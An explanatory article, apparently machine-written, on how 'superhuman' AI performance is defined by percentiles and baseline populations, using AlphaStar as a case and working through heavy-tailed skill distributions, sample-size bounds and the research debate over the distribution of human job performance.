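# What counts as superhuman when human skill distributions are heavy-tailed

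## What "superhuman" and "percentile" mean

In artificial intelligence research, "superhuman" describes a system that performs a task better than people do, but researchers disagree about how much better it has to be and which people it has to beat. Evaluators often settle both questions with a percentile, the percentage of some group of people whom the system outperforms, and count a high enough percentile as superhuman. But a percentile doesn't show whether the few people still ahead of the system are slightly better or enormously better. This matters most where ability is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small number of people are very far ahead of the rest. The percentile also depends on which group the evaluators choose.

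OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a report on safety tests of its language model o1, contains a claim of this kind. In one test, human graders rated the persuasiveness of arguments by OpenAI's models and by users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. OpenAI placed its models at about the 80th to 90th percentile of the human responses and wrote that it did not yet see "clear superhuman performance (> 95th percentile)".

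By that rule, a model is clearly superhuman once it does better than 95 in 100 replies on a discussion forum, although OpenAI got its figure by comparing single responses in random pairs, which is looser than ranking people. A professional speechwriter might consider this standard low. OpenAI also referred to a higher standard in its summary of the same persuasion tests, writing that o1 "does not outperform top human writers".

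### Scores, percentiles and baseline populations

Suppose a publisher plants 40 errors in a long text and asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults to find them. Each person's score is the number of errors they find, and the distribution of scores shows how many people got each score from 0 to 40. If an AI system finds 31 errors and 960 of the adults found fewer than 31, the system is at the 96th percentile.

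A percentile is the percentage of a stated group, called the baseline population, who score below a given score. Here the baseline population is randomly chosen adults. If the publisher gives the same text to 50 professional proofreaders and 20 of them find fewer than 31 errors, the system is at the 40th percentile of that group, although its own work hasn't changed. Under a 95th-percentile rule, the system is clearly superhuman compared with the adults but no better than the typical professional. Neither percentile would change if the best proofreader had found 39 errors instead of 33.

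### Four senses of "superhuman"

People who call a system superhuman, or who define a "superintelligence", generally have one of four comparisons in mind.

- **Above a set percentile** of some baseline population. OpenAI's remark about the 95th percentile belongs here.
- **Above the best individual.** Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reserve the word "superhuman" for this.
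- **Above the best team**, or above everything that people have so far produced. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set their bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) at large groups of experts.
- **Above the best by a set margin.** The definition of ASI in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) works this way.

Beating the best team and beating the best individual by a set margin both imply beating the best individual, but neither standard is always stricter than the other. A chess program could be far stronger than any grandmaster, while a mathematics program with a similar lead over any one mathematician might still lose to ten thousand of them working for a decade.

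### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a common scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They first reviewed nine earlier definitions. One popular version describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and they remarked that this leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

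Morris and colleagues rate AI systems by comparing them with people. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. From Competent upwards, they count percentiles only among adults who have the relevant skill, so an evaluator of English writing would compare the system with people who are literate and fluent in English.

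Morris and colleagues apply the ladder separately to narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and to general ones, which must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn it. In September 2023 they rated the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging overall. Their narrow Superhuman systems include AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the chess program Stockfish. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are one level lower, at Exceptional, even though Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Morris and colleagues call such placements approximate, but a strict reading of "outperforms 100% of humans" would support this one, since both programs lost a game in the matches they won.

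The Exceptional level covers a much wider range of ability than the percentages 99 and 100 suggest. If a million adults have a skill, 10,000 of them are above the 99th percentile, so as many as 10,000 people or as few as one could outdo a system at this level. The percentages don't measure how much ability separates those two extremes.

### The same percentile with a different population

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), another Google DeepMind group with some of the same members, chose different people for the comparison. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, they propose testing a system on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. The system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

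Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. They reason that testing the full human range requires wide sampling, while real-world tasks draw on abilities that people develop fully only as adults and usually hone at school. This population suits their purpose, but it is much easier to outperform than the skilled adults of the earlier scale, at least on tasks that require special training.

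To calculate the difference, let *q* be the share of the general sample who have some skill, and assume that everyone who has it outscores everyone who lacks it. A system at percentile *p* among the skilled is at percentile 100 − *q* × (100 − *p*) in the whole sample. The table applies this formula to the three percentile levels of the ladder.

| Share of the general sample with the skill | Competent (50th percentile of the skilled) | Expert (90th) | Exceptional (99th) |
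|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75th | 95th | 99.5th |
| 10% | 95th | 99th | 99.9th |
| 2% | 99th | 99.8th | 99.98th |

If one adult in ten has a skill, a system that equals the median skilled person is at the 95th percentile of the general sample, which is the line OpenAI drew for "clear superhuman performance". If only one adult in fifty has the skill, the same system is at the 99th percentile. The assumption behind the table simplifies reality. Skilled people and the general sample would differ about as much as the table suggests in legal drafting or organic chemistry, but far less in a faculty such as attention, which nearly everyone uses daily.

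Burnell and colleagues write that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample, but that such a result would call for further scrutiny because any practical sample is "unlikely to capture the full scope of human capabilities". For example, if 1,000 people are drawn at random from a country of 100 million adults, the chance that they include even one of the country's 100 best performers at a given task is about one in a thousand. Burnell and colleagues also consider a stronger test, in which the system has to equal or beat the highest score in the sample. The uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, they point out, and one gifted recruit can raise the maximum substantially.

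Other definitions of AGI compare systems with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and they equate this with the Competent level of the 2023 ladder. The two are not quite the same, because the ladder uses the median of skilled adults, whereas the median human lacks any skill that only one adult in ten has.

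### Teams, and the whole record of human work

Genewein and colleagues define an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts, rather than individuals, on virtually all tasks of human interest. They take a group's performance to be the best that a large, well-coordinated set of people could achieve, whether the result comes from its single best member or from many people together.

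To make the bar more concrete, Genewein and colleagues describe tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them and finish at least ten times faster. The technology is fixed at 2010 because better tools raise human performance over time, and people with unlimited access to tools could in principle match an ASI by building one and letting it do the work. Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition by obsolescence, under which a system is an ASI when adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They set it aside, partly because it may put the bar much higher.

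Writers also disagree about what to call performance at this level. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines full AGI as matching the combined ability of large collections of top experts, and uses "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. A system that slightly outperformed such a collection would therefore exceed this definition of AGI but only just meet the other text's definition of ASI.

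The forecasters at the AI Futures Project use the team comparison for a single occupation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ a team of the world's best researchers without AI. The project's 2025 model used research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments, and required the AI to match a staff in which every researcher was as skilled as the best one. That standard is demanding, but the AI can meet it without surpassing such a staff. An earlier version of the milestone also required 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. For work in general, Lifland and colleagues return to comparing AI with individuals, and describe AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

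An easier way to compare a system with humanity as a whole is to ask whether it has produced something nobody had produced before. Genewein and colleagues list several such results, including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. This comparison doesn't require recruiting a sample, because the baseline population is everyone who ever worked on the problem. It is narrower than a percentile in one respect, since a new proof shows that a system solved one problem people had not solved, but not how often it fails at problems that good mathematicians solve routinely. How much the proof shows also depends heavily on how hard people had tried to find one.

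### Beyond the best by a set margin

The AI Futures Project defines an ASI as a system whose lead over the best people, on almost every cognitive task, is twice as large as their own lead over the median professional. This definition has an advantage over the others because it uses the spread among people as its unit, so the bar is higher on tasks where the best people are further ahead of the median professional.

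It needs a way to measure the gaps, and the project supplies one in its notes. Imagine drawing people without end from the process that produced the real population, as if from many parallel Earths. Find the percentile of the AI system in that endless population. Then convert the percentile into a number of standard deviations above the median (a standard deviation being the usual unit of spread), using the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Call the result *s*. The requirement is

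*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × (*s*(best human) − *s*(median)).

The median is zero on this scale, so the system must be three times as many standard deviations above the median as the best human. The parallel Earths are needed because a system that beats everyone alive is at the 100th percentile of the real population, which a bell curve places infinitely many standard deviations above the median.

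In a profession of 1,000 people, the best member stands at about the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median, which puts the bar for an ASI at 9.3 standard deviations. On a bell curve, about one person in 10^20 is that good. In a profession of a million people, the best member stands at about 4.8 standard deviations, and the bar rises to more than 14. An ASI would therefore have to be further above the median in a large profession than in a small one, only because more people work in it. The AI Futures Project noticed this problem and redefined its "median professional" as the median that would result if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, trained professionally for the task.

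The revised definition specifies a population, but an imaginary one. No one can test a system against people who would be born once in 10^20 births, and how well such people would perform depends on the shape of the distribution far beyond any data. The definition serves a forecasting model, where it marks a point on a curve, but using it to test a real system would require a good deal of guesswork.

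### One program, four verdicts

AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft II, is a good case for trying out the four senses because its makers tested it against a large, well-documented population of players. In the game, two players each choose one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), then build an economy and command an army in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the finished program played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, and won 61 of 90 games, 30 with each race.

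Battle.net gives players a rating much like the Elo rating in chess. AlphaStar reached 6,275 as Protoss (99.93rd percentile), 6,048 as Terran (99.86th) and 5,835 as Zerg (99.76th), which Vinyals and colleagues summarised as above 99.8% of ranked human players. AlphaStar would count as superhuman with all three races if the threshold were the 95th or 99th percentile, but only with Protoss if it were the 99.9th.

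The baseline population was the roughly 90,000 people who had played enough in recent months for the European server to place them in a league. DeepMind's (2019) announcement described them more loosely as "active players on Battle.net". The strongest players may not have been in Europe. According to PC Gamer's *Serral becomes first non-Korean to win StarCraft 2's biggest prize*, no player from outside Korea had won the game's most prestigious tournament until Joona "Serral" Sotala, from Finland, did so in 2018. Even within the European population, the percentiles imply that about 60 players were rated above AlphaStar's Protoss and more than 200 above its Zerg.

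Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player and co-author of the study, had an average rating of 6,336, higher than AlphaStar's rating with any race. By the rating system's formula, he would win about 54% of games against AlphaStar's Protoss, 69% against its Terran and 81% against its Zerg. AlphaStar was therefore not rated above the best individual player. TLO also wrote that its control of the game "doesn't feel superhuman".

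The different senses of "superhuman" largely explain why outside researchers disagreed about AlphaStar. In Scientific American's October 2019 news report *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, Jon Dodge of Oregon State University said he had not expected AI to "essentially be superhuman in this domain so quickly". In the same report, Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland called AlphaStar the strongest AI system for any StarCraft game but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". Both can be right if Dodge was comparing AlphaStar with the ranked players and Churchill was comparing it with the world champion.

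AlphaStar's games against named professionals suggest the opposite, though the playing conditions make them weaker evidence. In December 2018 a preliminary version won all ten games against TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, whom DeepMind (2019) described as one of the world's strongest professionals. That version could act more often than the later one and did not have to move a camera to see different parts of the map. It played a single race on a single map, and TLO was not playing the race he used professionally. A prototype that had to use a camera then lost one game to MaNa. In November 2019, spectators reported that AlphaStar beat Serral four games to one at the BlizzCon fan convention, where Serral had neither his own equipment nor his usual key settings.

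How much these wins count depends on how one defines the contest. A person watches a screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, while AlphaStar received lists of units with their attributes and issued commands as coordinates, as AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out. The team capped the later version at 22 actions in any five seconds, and professional players advised on the limits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that blind games against changing opponents do not directly measure how well the program would do against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for its weaknesses. Churchill thought it was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. A match against a champion who had a month to prepare would test the best-individual sense of "superhuman" better than a few games at a convention, but these results include no such match.

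This form of StarCraft II is played one-on-one, so no team result exists. If the best team can field its best member, as Genewein and colleagues allow, then a program rated below TLO also falls short of the team. Dota 2, a team video game, offers a more literal test. Vinyals and colleagues report that the program OpenAI Five defeated a team of professionals and 99.4% of online players, under simplified rules and with a restricted choice of characters.

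AlphaStar fell far short of superhuman in the margin sense. If the 90,000 ranked European players stand in for the trained population that the AI Futures Project has in mind, the best of them would be about 4.2 standard deviations above the median on a bell curve, and the project's rule would require about 12.7. AlphaStar's percentiles convert to 3.2 standard deviations for Protoss, 3.0 for Terran and 2.8 for Zerg.

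## What a percentile leaves out when a few people are far ahead

The conversion of AlphaStar's percentiles into standard deviations assumed that ability among StarCraft players follows a bell curve. Under a different curve, the same percentiles would correspond to a different distance between the program and the best player, and for some curves that distance would be enormous.

### The normal, lognormal and Pareto distributions

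A quantile formula turns a percentile into a score. Let *p* be the percentile written as a fraction, so the 95th percentile is *p* = 0.95, and let x_p be the score that a fraction *p* of people fall below.

The **normal distribution**, or bell curve, arises when many small, independent influences add up. Its quantile formula is

x_p = μ + σ z_p

where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and z_p is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which that percentile lies on any bell curve. It is 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th. On a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the usual scale for IQ, the 95th percentile is therefore 100 + 15 × 1.645, or about 125.

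In a **lognormal distribution**, the logarithm of the score follows a bell curve. This shape arises when influences multiply: a researcher who has twice as many ideas as a colleague, and finishes twice as large a share of them, produces four times as many results. If *m* is the median and σ is the standard deviation of the (natural) logarithm, then

x_p = m e^(σ z_p).

When σ is 1, a person one standard deviation above the median on the logarithmic scale scores 2.7 times the median, and a person two standard deviations above it scores 7.4 times the median.

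The **Pareto distribution**, or power law, starts at some minimum score x_min. The share of people above a score *x* is (x_min / *x*)^α, where α is the tail exponent. Setting that share equal to 1 − *p* and solving for the score gives

x_p = x_min (1 − p)^(−1/α).

When α is 2, doubling the score cuts the number of people above it to a quarter, however far above the minimum one starts. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, estimated an exponent equivalent to an α of about 2 for citations to scientific papers with at least 100 citations. (His figures are higher by one because they describe the density of the distribution rather than the share above a score.) He also warned that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, and that other curves can span as many orders of magnitude.

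A tail is heavy in the strict sense only if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Lognormal and Pareto tails meet this definition, but the exponential does not, even though it stretches much further than a bell curve. In an exponential distribution, half of people score above the median, a quarter above twice the median, an eighth above three times the median, and so on. The distinction matters in practice because Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, judged exponential-type tails the likely best description of 75% of their 229 samples of people's work output.

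### The distance between the 99th percentile and the top

The table gives scores as multiples of the median. "One in 8 billion" is the score that one person in 8 billion exceeds, roughly the best score there would be if everyone alive had learned the skill.

| Distribution | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | One in 8 billion | Top score ÷ 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 100, standard deviation 15) | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 1.4 |
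| Exponential | 4.3 | 6.6 | 33 | 5 |
| Lognormal (σ = 1) | 5.2 | 10.2 | 560 | 55 |
| Pareto (α = 2) | 3.2 | 7.1 | 63,000 | 8,900 |

For the largest entry, 1 − *p* is one in 8 billion, so the formula gives a score of about 89,400 times the minimum (the square root of 8 billion). The median is about 1.41 times the minimum (the square root of 2), so the top score is about 63,000 times the median.

On the bell curve, an AI system at the 99th percentile scores 135 and the best person alive scores about 195. Under the Pareto distribution, the best person scores almost 9,000 times as much as a system at the same percentile. An evaluator would report "99th percentile" in both cases.

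The percentiles that evaluators can measure are a poor guide to scores at the very top. At the 99th percentile the lognormal score is higher than the Pareto score, and at the 99.9th they are almost equal, at 22.0 and 22.4 times the median. Yet at the top the Pareto score is more than 100 times the lognormal one. The exponential and Pareto scores are also close at the 99th percentile, at 6.6 and 7.1 times the median, but differ almost two-thousandfold at the top. A sample of a few hundred people includes only a few from above the 99th percentile, so it provides little evidence for choosing between these curves.

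For the same reason, the column for one person in 8 billion is an extrapolation and could be badly wrong for a real skill. Some skills have a ceiling. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (2025) fitted a curve to the fastest sprinters and found that the curve ends at a finite speed, with the men's world record very close to the limit. A Pareto curve has no upper limit, so it would be wrong for the best sprinters even if it fitted the merely good ones well.

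A percentile also leaves out how much the people above it produce. Newman showed that under a power law, the top fraction *q* of people account for a share *q*^(1 − 1/α) of the total, in the notation used here. If α is 2, the top 1% produce 10% of the total. If α is 1.1, about what Newman estimated for the largest American fortunes, they account for 66%. On the bell curve in the table, their share is 1.4%. So in a field with an α of 1.1, a system could outperform 99% of people and still be worse than those who produce two-thirds of the output.

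### How the best of a group improves with its size

Evaluators often compare an AI system with the best person they tested. The more people they test, the better that person is likely to be, and how much better depends on the shape of the skill distribution.

If *n* people are picked at random, the chance that all of them score below x_p is *p*^*n*. So the typical best score, which the best person exceeds in half of such groups, is the score at *p* = 0.5^(1/*n*). The next table lists this score for three group sizes, again in multiples of the median person's score.

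| Distribution | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 100, standard deviation 15) | 1.22 | 1.48 | 1.72 |
| Exponential | 3.9 | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| Lognormal (σ = 1) | 4.5 | 24 | 125 |
| Pareto (α = 2) | 2.7 | 27 | 850 |

Suppose an AI system scores five times the median on a task where human scores follow the Pareto curve. It would probably beat everyone in a group of ten, but the best of a thousand people would typically score five times as much as the system. Whether the system is "better than everyone we tested" therefore depends on how many people the study tests, even with the same system and the same population.

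On a bell curve the best score rises slowly, and ever more slowly as the group grows. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average best of *n* people, in standard deviations above the mean, that holds for groups of 2 to 100 million:

(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4.

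If scores are normally distributed, the best score among 1,000 people is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Max Grossmann's direct numerical calculation gives the same figure. On the IQ scale, going from 1,000 people to 10,000 raises the average best score by about 9 points, while going from 1 million to 10 million raises it by between 6 and 7.

Under an exponential distribution, each tenfold increase in the group adds the same amount to the best score, about 3.3 times the median. Under a lognormal distribution, it multiplies the best score by a factor that shrinks as the group grows, from about 1.8 between 1,000 and 10,000 people to about 1.55 between 1 million and 10 million. The factor stays the same only under a power law. Newman gives a rough argument for this: the best of *n* people should be near the score that one person in *n* exceeds, and for a power law that score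 grows as *n*^(1/α). A group ten times larger therefore has a best score about 3.2 times higher if α is 2, and ten times higher if α is 1.

The average best score in a group is less useful here than the typical one, because a few groups happen to include someone extraordinary, which raises the average. For groups of 1,000 people on the Pareto curve, Newman's formula gives an average best score of 40 times the median score, compared with a typical best score of 27 times the median.

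On a bell curve, the best person's lead over the second best shrinks as the group grows. Under a power law, according to the textbook *Theory of Financial Risk*, the largest value is on the order of 2^(1/α) times the second largest, however large the group. That is 1.4 times for an α of 2 and twice for an α of 1. A study that misses the single best person in a population therefore understates the top score only slightly if ability is normally distributed, but possibly by half if ability follows a power law with an α of 1.

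The 100 best German men have higher chess ratings than the 100 best German women, but far more men play. *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009) calculated that 96% of the difference would be expected from the numbers of players alone. Charness and Gerchak had proposed this explanation earlier. *Gender differences in SCRABBLE performance and associated engagement in purposeful practice activities* illustrates their idea with two groups of identical ability, one of 100 million people and one of 50,000: the top ten of the larger group would be much better on average. Howard rejected the explanation because changes in the gap between the top men and women did not follow changes in participation. *Participation rates and the difference in performance of women and men* replied that his analysis was misleading. Even if participation doesn't fully explain the gap in chess, the statistical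 effect is not in doubt, and it applies equally when an AI system is compared with "the best human" from a small study.

### What beating everyone in a sample shows

Suppose an AI system beats all ten people in a study. Its percentile in the sample is 100, but its percentile in the population could be much lower, because ten people picked at random might all be unremarkable.

The same reasoning as before gives a lower limit. If the system's true percentile is *p*, the chance that it beats all *n* people is *p*^*n*. For *n* = 10 and *p* = 0.74, that chance is about 5%. If the true percentile were any lower, a clean sweep would be rarer still. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the system is above the 74th percentile, but can't claim more than that at this level of confidence. For a group of any size, the limit is

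p = 0.05^(1/n).

Beating 59 people out of 59 shows that a system is above the 95th percentile, and beating 299 out of 299 shows that it is above the 99th. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) lists both sample sizes in a table and applies the formula behind them, Wilks' formula, to nuclear waste. To show that it is above the 99.9th percentile, a system would have to beat 2,995 people without a loss.

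Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the equivalent limit on the true rate of side effects and cautioned against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless. The "rule of three" approximates this limit as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of people tested. If none of 100 people tested beats the system, up to about 3% of the population still might.

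If a few people beat the system, evaluators can use the more general version of the formula in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026). It adds up the probabilities of every number of people scoring lower than the system, from zero to one fewer than it actually beat. One loss raises the number of people needed from 59 to 93 for the 95th percentile, and from 299 to 473 for the 99th. In the earlier proofreading example, the AI system was at the 96th percentile of 1,000 adults, but the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it is above about the 94.8th percentile of all adults, just short of a 95th-percentile threshold.

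Wilks' formula works for any continuous distribution, heavy-tailed or not, but it gives no information about scores. A system that beats 299 people is very probably above the 99th percentile, yet the best person alive could still be 1.4 or 8,900 times as good.

Fitting a bell curve to get more out of a small sample can mislead an evaluator when the distribution is skewed. Blatman and colleagues drew 5,000 samples from a lognormal distribution and used a bell curve to estimate how often values exceed a threshold that 5% of them actually exceed. The estimate was too low in 68% of samples of ten and 71% of samples of 30. For human scores with that shape, the method would usually understate how many people are better than the AI system.

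The best score in one sample is also an unreliable benchmark for the next. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes a simulation with 1,000 samples of 59 values each, and notes that any sample has an even chance of a higher maximum than the one before. So a system that barely beats the best of 59 people has an even chance of losing to someone in a second group of 59. If the second group has 1,000 people, the chance is about 94%.

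### When the limit doesn't hold

Wilks' formula assumes that the people are a random sample of the population the evaluator wants to describe. McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian (2026), in *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias*, simulated what happens when they are not. Studies that recruit patients who already have a disease are more likely to include those who survive longer. In almost every case McVittie and colleagues tried, biased samples of this kind, sized with the standard formula, covered the intended share of the population far less than the intended 95% of the time.

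Tests of AI systems can have a similar bias, because the best people in a field are often too busy or too expensive to take part. Suppose the top 5% never sign up. A system that beats 299 volunteers is then above the 99th percentile of volunteers, which is only the 94th percentile of the whole population. Testing 10,000 volunteers wouldn't help, since the best people would still be missing. McVittie and colleagues can correct for a bias, but only if they know something about how the sample differs from the population.

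The formula also treats the AI system's score as exact. Burnell and colleagues note that a system given the same task several times can produce very different results. An evaluator who compares the best of several runs with one attempt by each person will place the system too high.

People's scores also depend on the test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people and 20 AI models on 960 questions about images. Thirteen models had a higher average score than people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. Only six did better than people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Kang and colleagues point out that even the slower condition doesn't show the limit of human ability, because participants couldn't zoom in on small details.

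Readers often can't work out the confidence limit because the published reports lack the necessary numbers. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on benchmarks of this kind. About half included no human results, and another 28% gave a human score without the number of people tested, leaving roughly one in five with both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report how many people they tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and the statistical uncertainty of the human results.

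### What percentiles do well

Percentiles have several advantages, some of which matter most when the tail is heavy. One is that they don't require a unit. A person's rank stays the same if an evaluator replaces every score with its logarithm, or with any other measure that keeps people in the same order. Burnell and colleagues can therefore put memory, reasoning and social cognition on one chart, even though these abilities have no common unit.

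Outliers hardly affect percentiles. Suppose one of 1,000 people in a sample scores 63,000 times the median. That person adds 63 times the median to the sample's average score, but can lower an AI system's percentile by no more than a tenth of a point. Standard deviations are even more sensitive to outliers than averages are. Newman's formulas imply that a power law with an α of 2 or less has no finite standard deviation, so a sample's standard deviation depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include someone extraordinary. "Five standard deviations above the mean" would then have no stable meaning, though "above the 99th percentile" still would.

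Percentiles are also the right measure of how many people a system outperforms. An AI system at the 90th percentile of a tax authority's 20,000 clerks does better work than 18,000 of them, however skilled the best clerk is. But a drug company hoping for one exceptional discovery wants to know whether a system can match its few best chemists, and the 90th percentile gives almost no information about them.

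## Evidence on the shape of human performance

Psychologists who study work have argued since 2012 about whether human performance follows a bell curve or a power law. Most of their data are counts of output, such as articles, goals or sales, and much of the argument is about whether these counts measure performance.

### Articles, awards, elections and goals

Personnel researchers long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve, and some built the assumption into their data. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, cite a 1953 appraisal system that used "a forced normal distribution of judgments". They also describe the advice to remove or scale down an employee's sales figures when they are far above everyone else's. To test the assumption, they collected 198 samples covering 633,263 people.

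| Group | People | What O'Boyle and Aguinis counted | Samples closer to a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 490,185 | Articles in the top five journals of their field, January 2000 to June 2009 | 54 of 54 |
| Entertainers | 17,750 | Award nominations, places on bestseller and best-of lists | 42 of 42 |
| Politicians | 42,745 | Elections won, or time in office | 31 of 42 |
| Athletes (successes) | 25,283 | Home runs, goals, points, wins, medals | 42 of 43 |
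| Athletes (failures) | 57,300 | Fielding errors, yellow cards, turnovers, penalty minutes | 17 of 17 |

For each sample, they fitted a normal curve and a power law and measured how far each was from the data using chi-square. To calculate it, they divided the scores into ranges and took the difference between the actual number of people in each range and the number expected from the curve. They squared each difference, divided it by the expected number, and added up the results. By this measure, the power law fit better in 186 of the 198 samples (94%).

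In the research samples, the average misfit was 44 trillion for the normal curve and about 24,000 for the power law. The figures are this large because the measure divides by the number of people the curve predicts in each range. If a curve predicts a trillionth of a person in a range that contains one real person, that person alone adds a trillion to the total. The trillions therefore show that a bell curve fits the few most productive researchers very badly, but not that a power law fits them well. In agricultural science, a bell curve predicts that about 35 of the 25,006 researchers would have more than 9.5 articles, but 460 did.

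O'Boyle and Aguinis also calculated that the top 1% of researchers produced 10% of the articles and the top 5% produced 26%. A power law with an α of 2 gives shares of 10% and 22%, and a lognormal curve with a σ of 1 gives 9% and 26%. Both are close to the data, so these shares can't show which curve is right.

### Two candidates were too few

A bell curve was unlikely to fit O'Boyle and Aguinis's data. They included only researchers with at least one article, and the average in agricultural science was 1.9. A bell curve with that average and the observed standard deviation would give 23% of the researchers fewer than zero articles. Almost any lopsided curve would have fit the data better, and the power law was the only one they tried.

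Data from one ice hockey season show why the choice of candidate distributions matters. *Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016) looked at the 570 skaters who played at least half the games of the National Hockey League's 2013–14 season. They scored 10.86 goals on average, and six of them scored 37 or more. Under a bell curve, fewer than one player would be expected to score that many, compared with about 19 under an exponential curve with the same average. The real tail was longer than a bell curve's but shorter than an exponential curve's, so it wasn't heavy in the strict sense.

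A test that compares only a bell curve and a power law can't show whether some other distribution fits better than both. O'Boyle and Aguinis ran such a test on single teams in a single season of football, baseball and hockey, with 9 to 30 athletes in each sample. The power law fit better than the bell curve in 84 of 94 cases.

Eleven of the 12 samples that favoured the normal curve were legislatures, and the other was rushing yards in American college football. O'Boyle and Aguinis suggested that elections are too coarse a measure, because a candidate who wins by 1% gets the same score as one who wins by 25%. They also thought that the strongest politicians may leave for higher office.

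Another possible explanation is how they collected the data. All 11 samples list a legislature's members on a single date and how long each had served, whereas the power law fit better in every sample that covered a legislature's history. A member who serves for 20 years is ten times as likely to be in office on a given date as one who serves for two. Lists of sitting members therefore leave out most short careers, much as the medical studies that McVittie and colleagues simulated miss patients who die early.

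### Results, behaviour and missing people

Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied to O'Boyle and Aguinis in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014). They thought that the extreme skew might come from the measures, and they listed seven conditions that a measure must meet before anyone can infer the distribution of job performance from it:

1. It reflects behaviour.
2. It combines several behaviours.
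3. It includes the full range of performers.
4. It includes the full range of performance.
5. It covers a limited period.
6. It compares people in comparable jobs.
7. Motivation doesn't distort it.

Many of the 198 samples fail at least one condition. The sample of career home runs, for instance, contains about 1,000 baseball players, none of whom hit fewer than 75. The sample of goals in England's Premier League combines defenders and strikers. Motivation can distort results in the other direction. Joo and colleagues mention taxi drivers with a daily income target, whose earnings may be more alike than their abilities.

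The first condition matters most to the dispute. Beck and colleagues define a saleswoman's performance as what she does at work and treat her revenue as a consequence of it. They agreed, as Aguinis and colleagues point out, that the variables O'Boyle and Aguinis had studied were far from normally distributed, but did not consider those variables to be job performance. Aguinis and colleagues then replaced the word "performance" with "productivity" in their own work. The two groups therefore disagree more about what the data measure than about the data themselves. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system can outsell the best salespeople needs the distribution of results, even if the behaviour that produces them is normally distributed.

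The third and fourth conditions concern people and scores missing from the data. In *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, Marritt considers the reply's key demonstration to be that a sample from only the top of a normal curve is highly skewed, even though the whole population is normally distributed.

On the IQ scale, for example, the top 1% are the people who score above about 135. Half of them are within 4 points of that cut-off, nine in ten are within 12, and 99 in 100 are within 21. If a researcher saw only this group and counted only the points above the cut-off, the scores would look almost exponentially distributed, and the best person in 100 would have more than five times the median score. Award nominations resemble such a count, because everyone in a sample of Emmy nominees was good enough to get at least one nomination.

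Leaving out ordinary performers can skew a sample from a normal population, but it cannot produce a tail heavier than exponential, because the top of a bell curve always falls slightly faster than an exponential curve. A tail that heavy appears only if the results themselves are heavy-tailed or something else stretches them.

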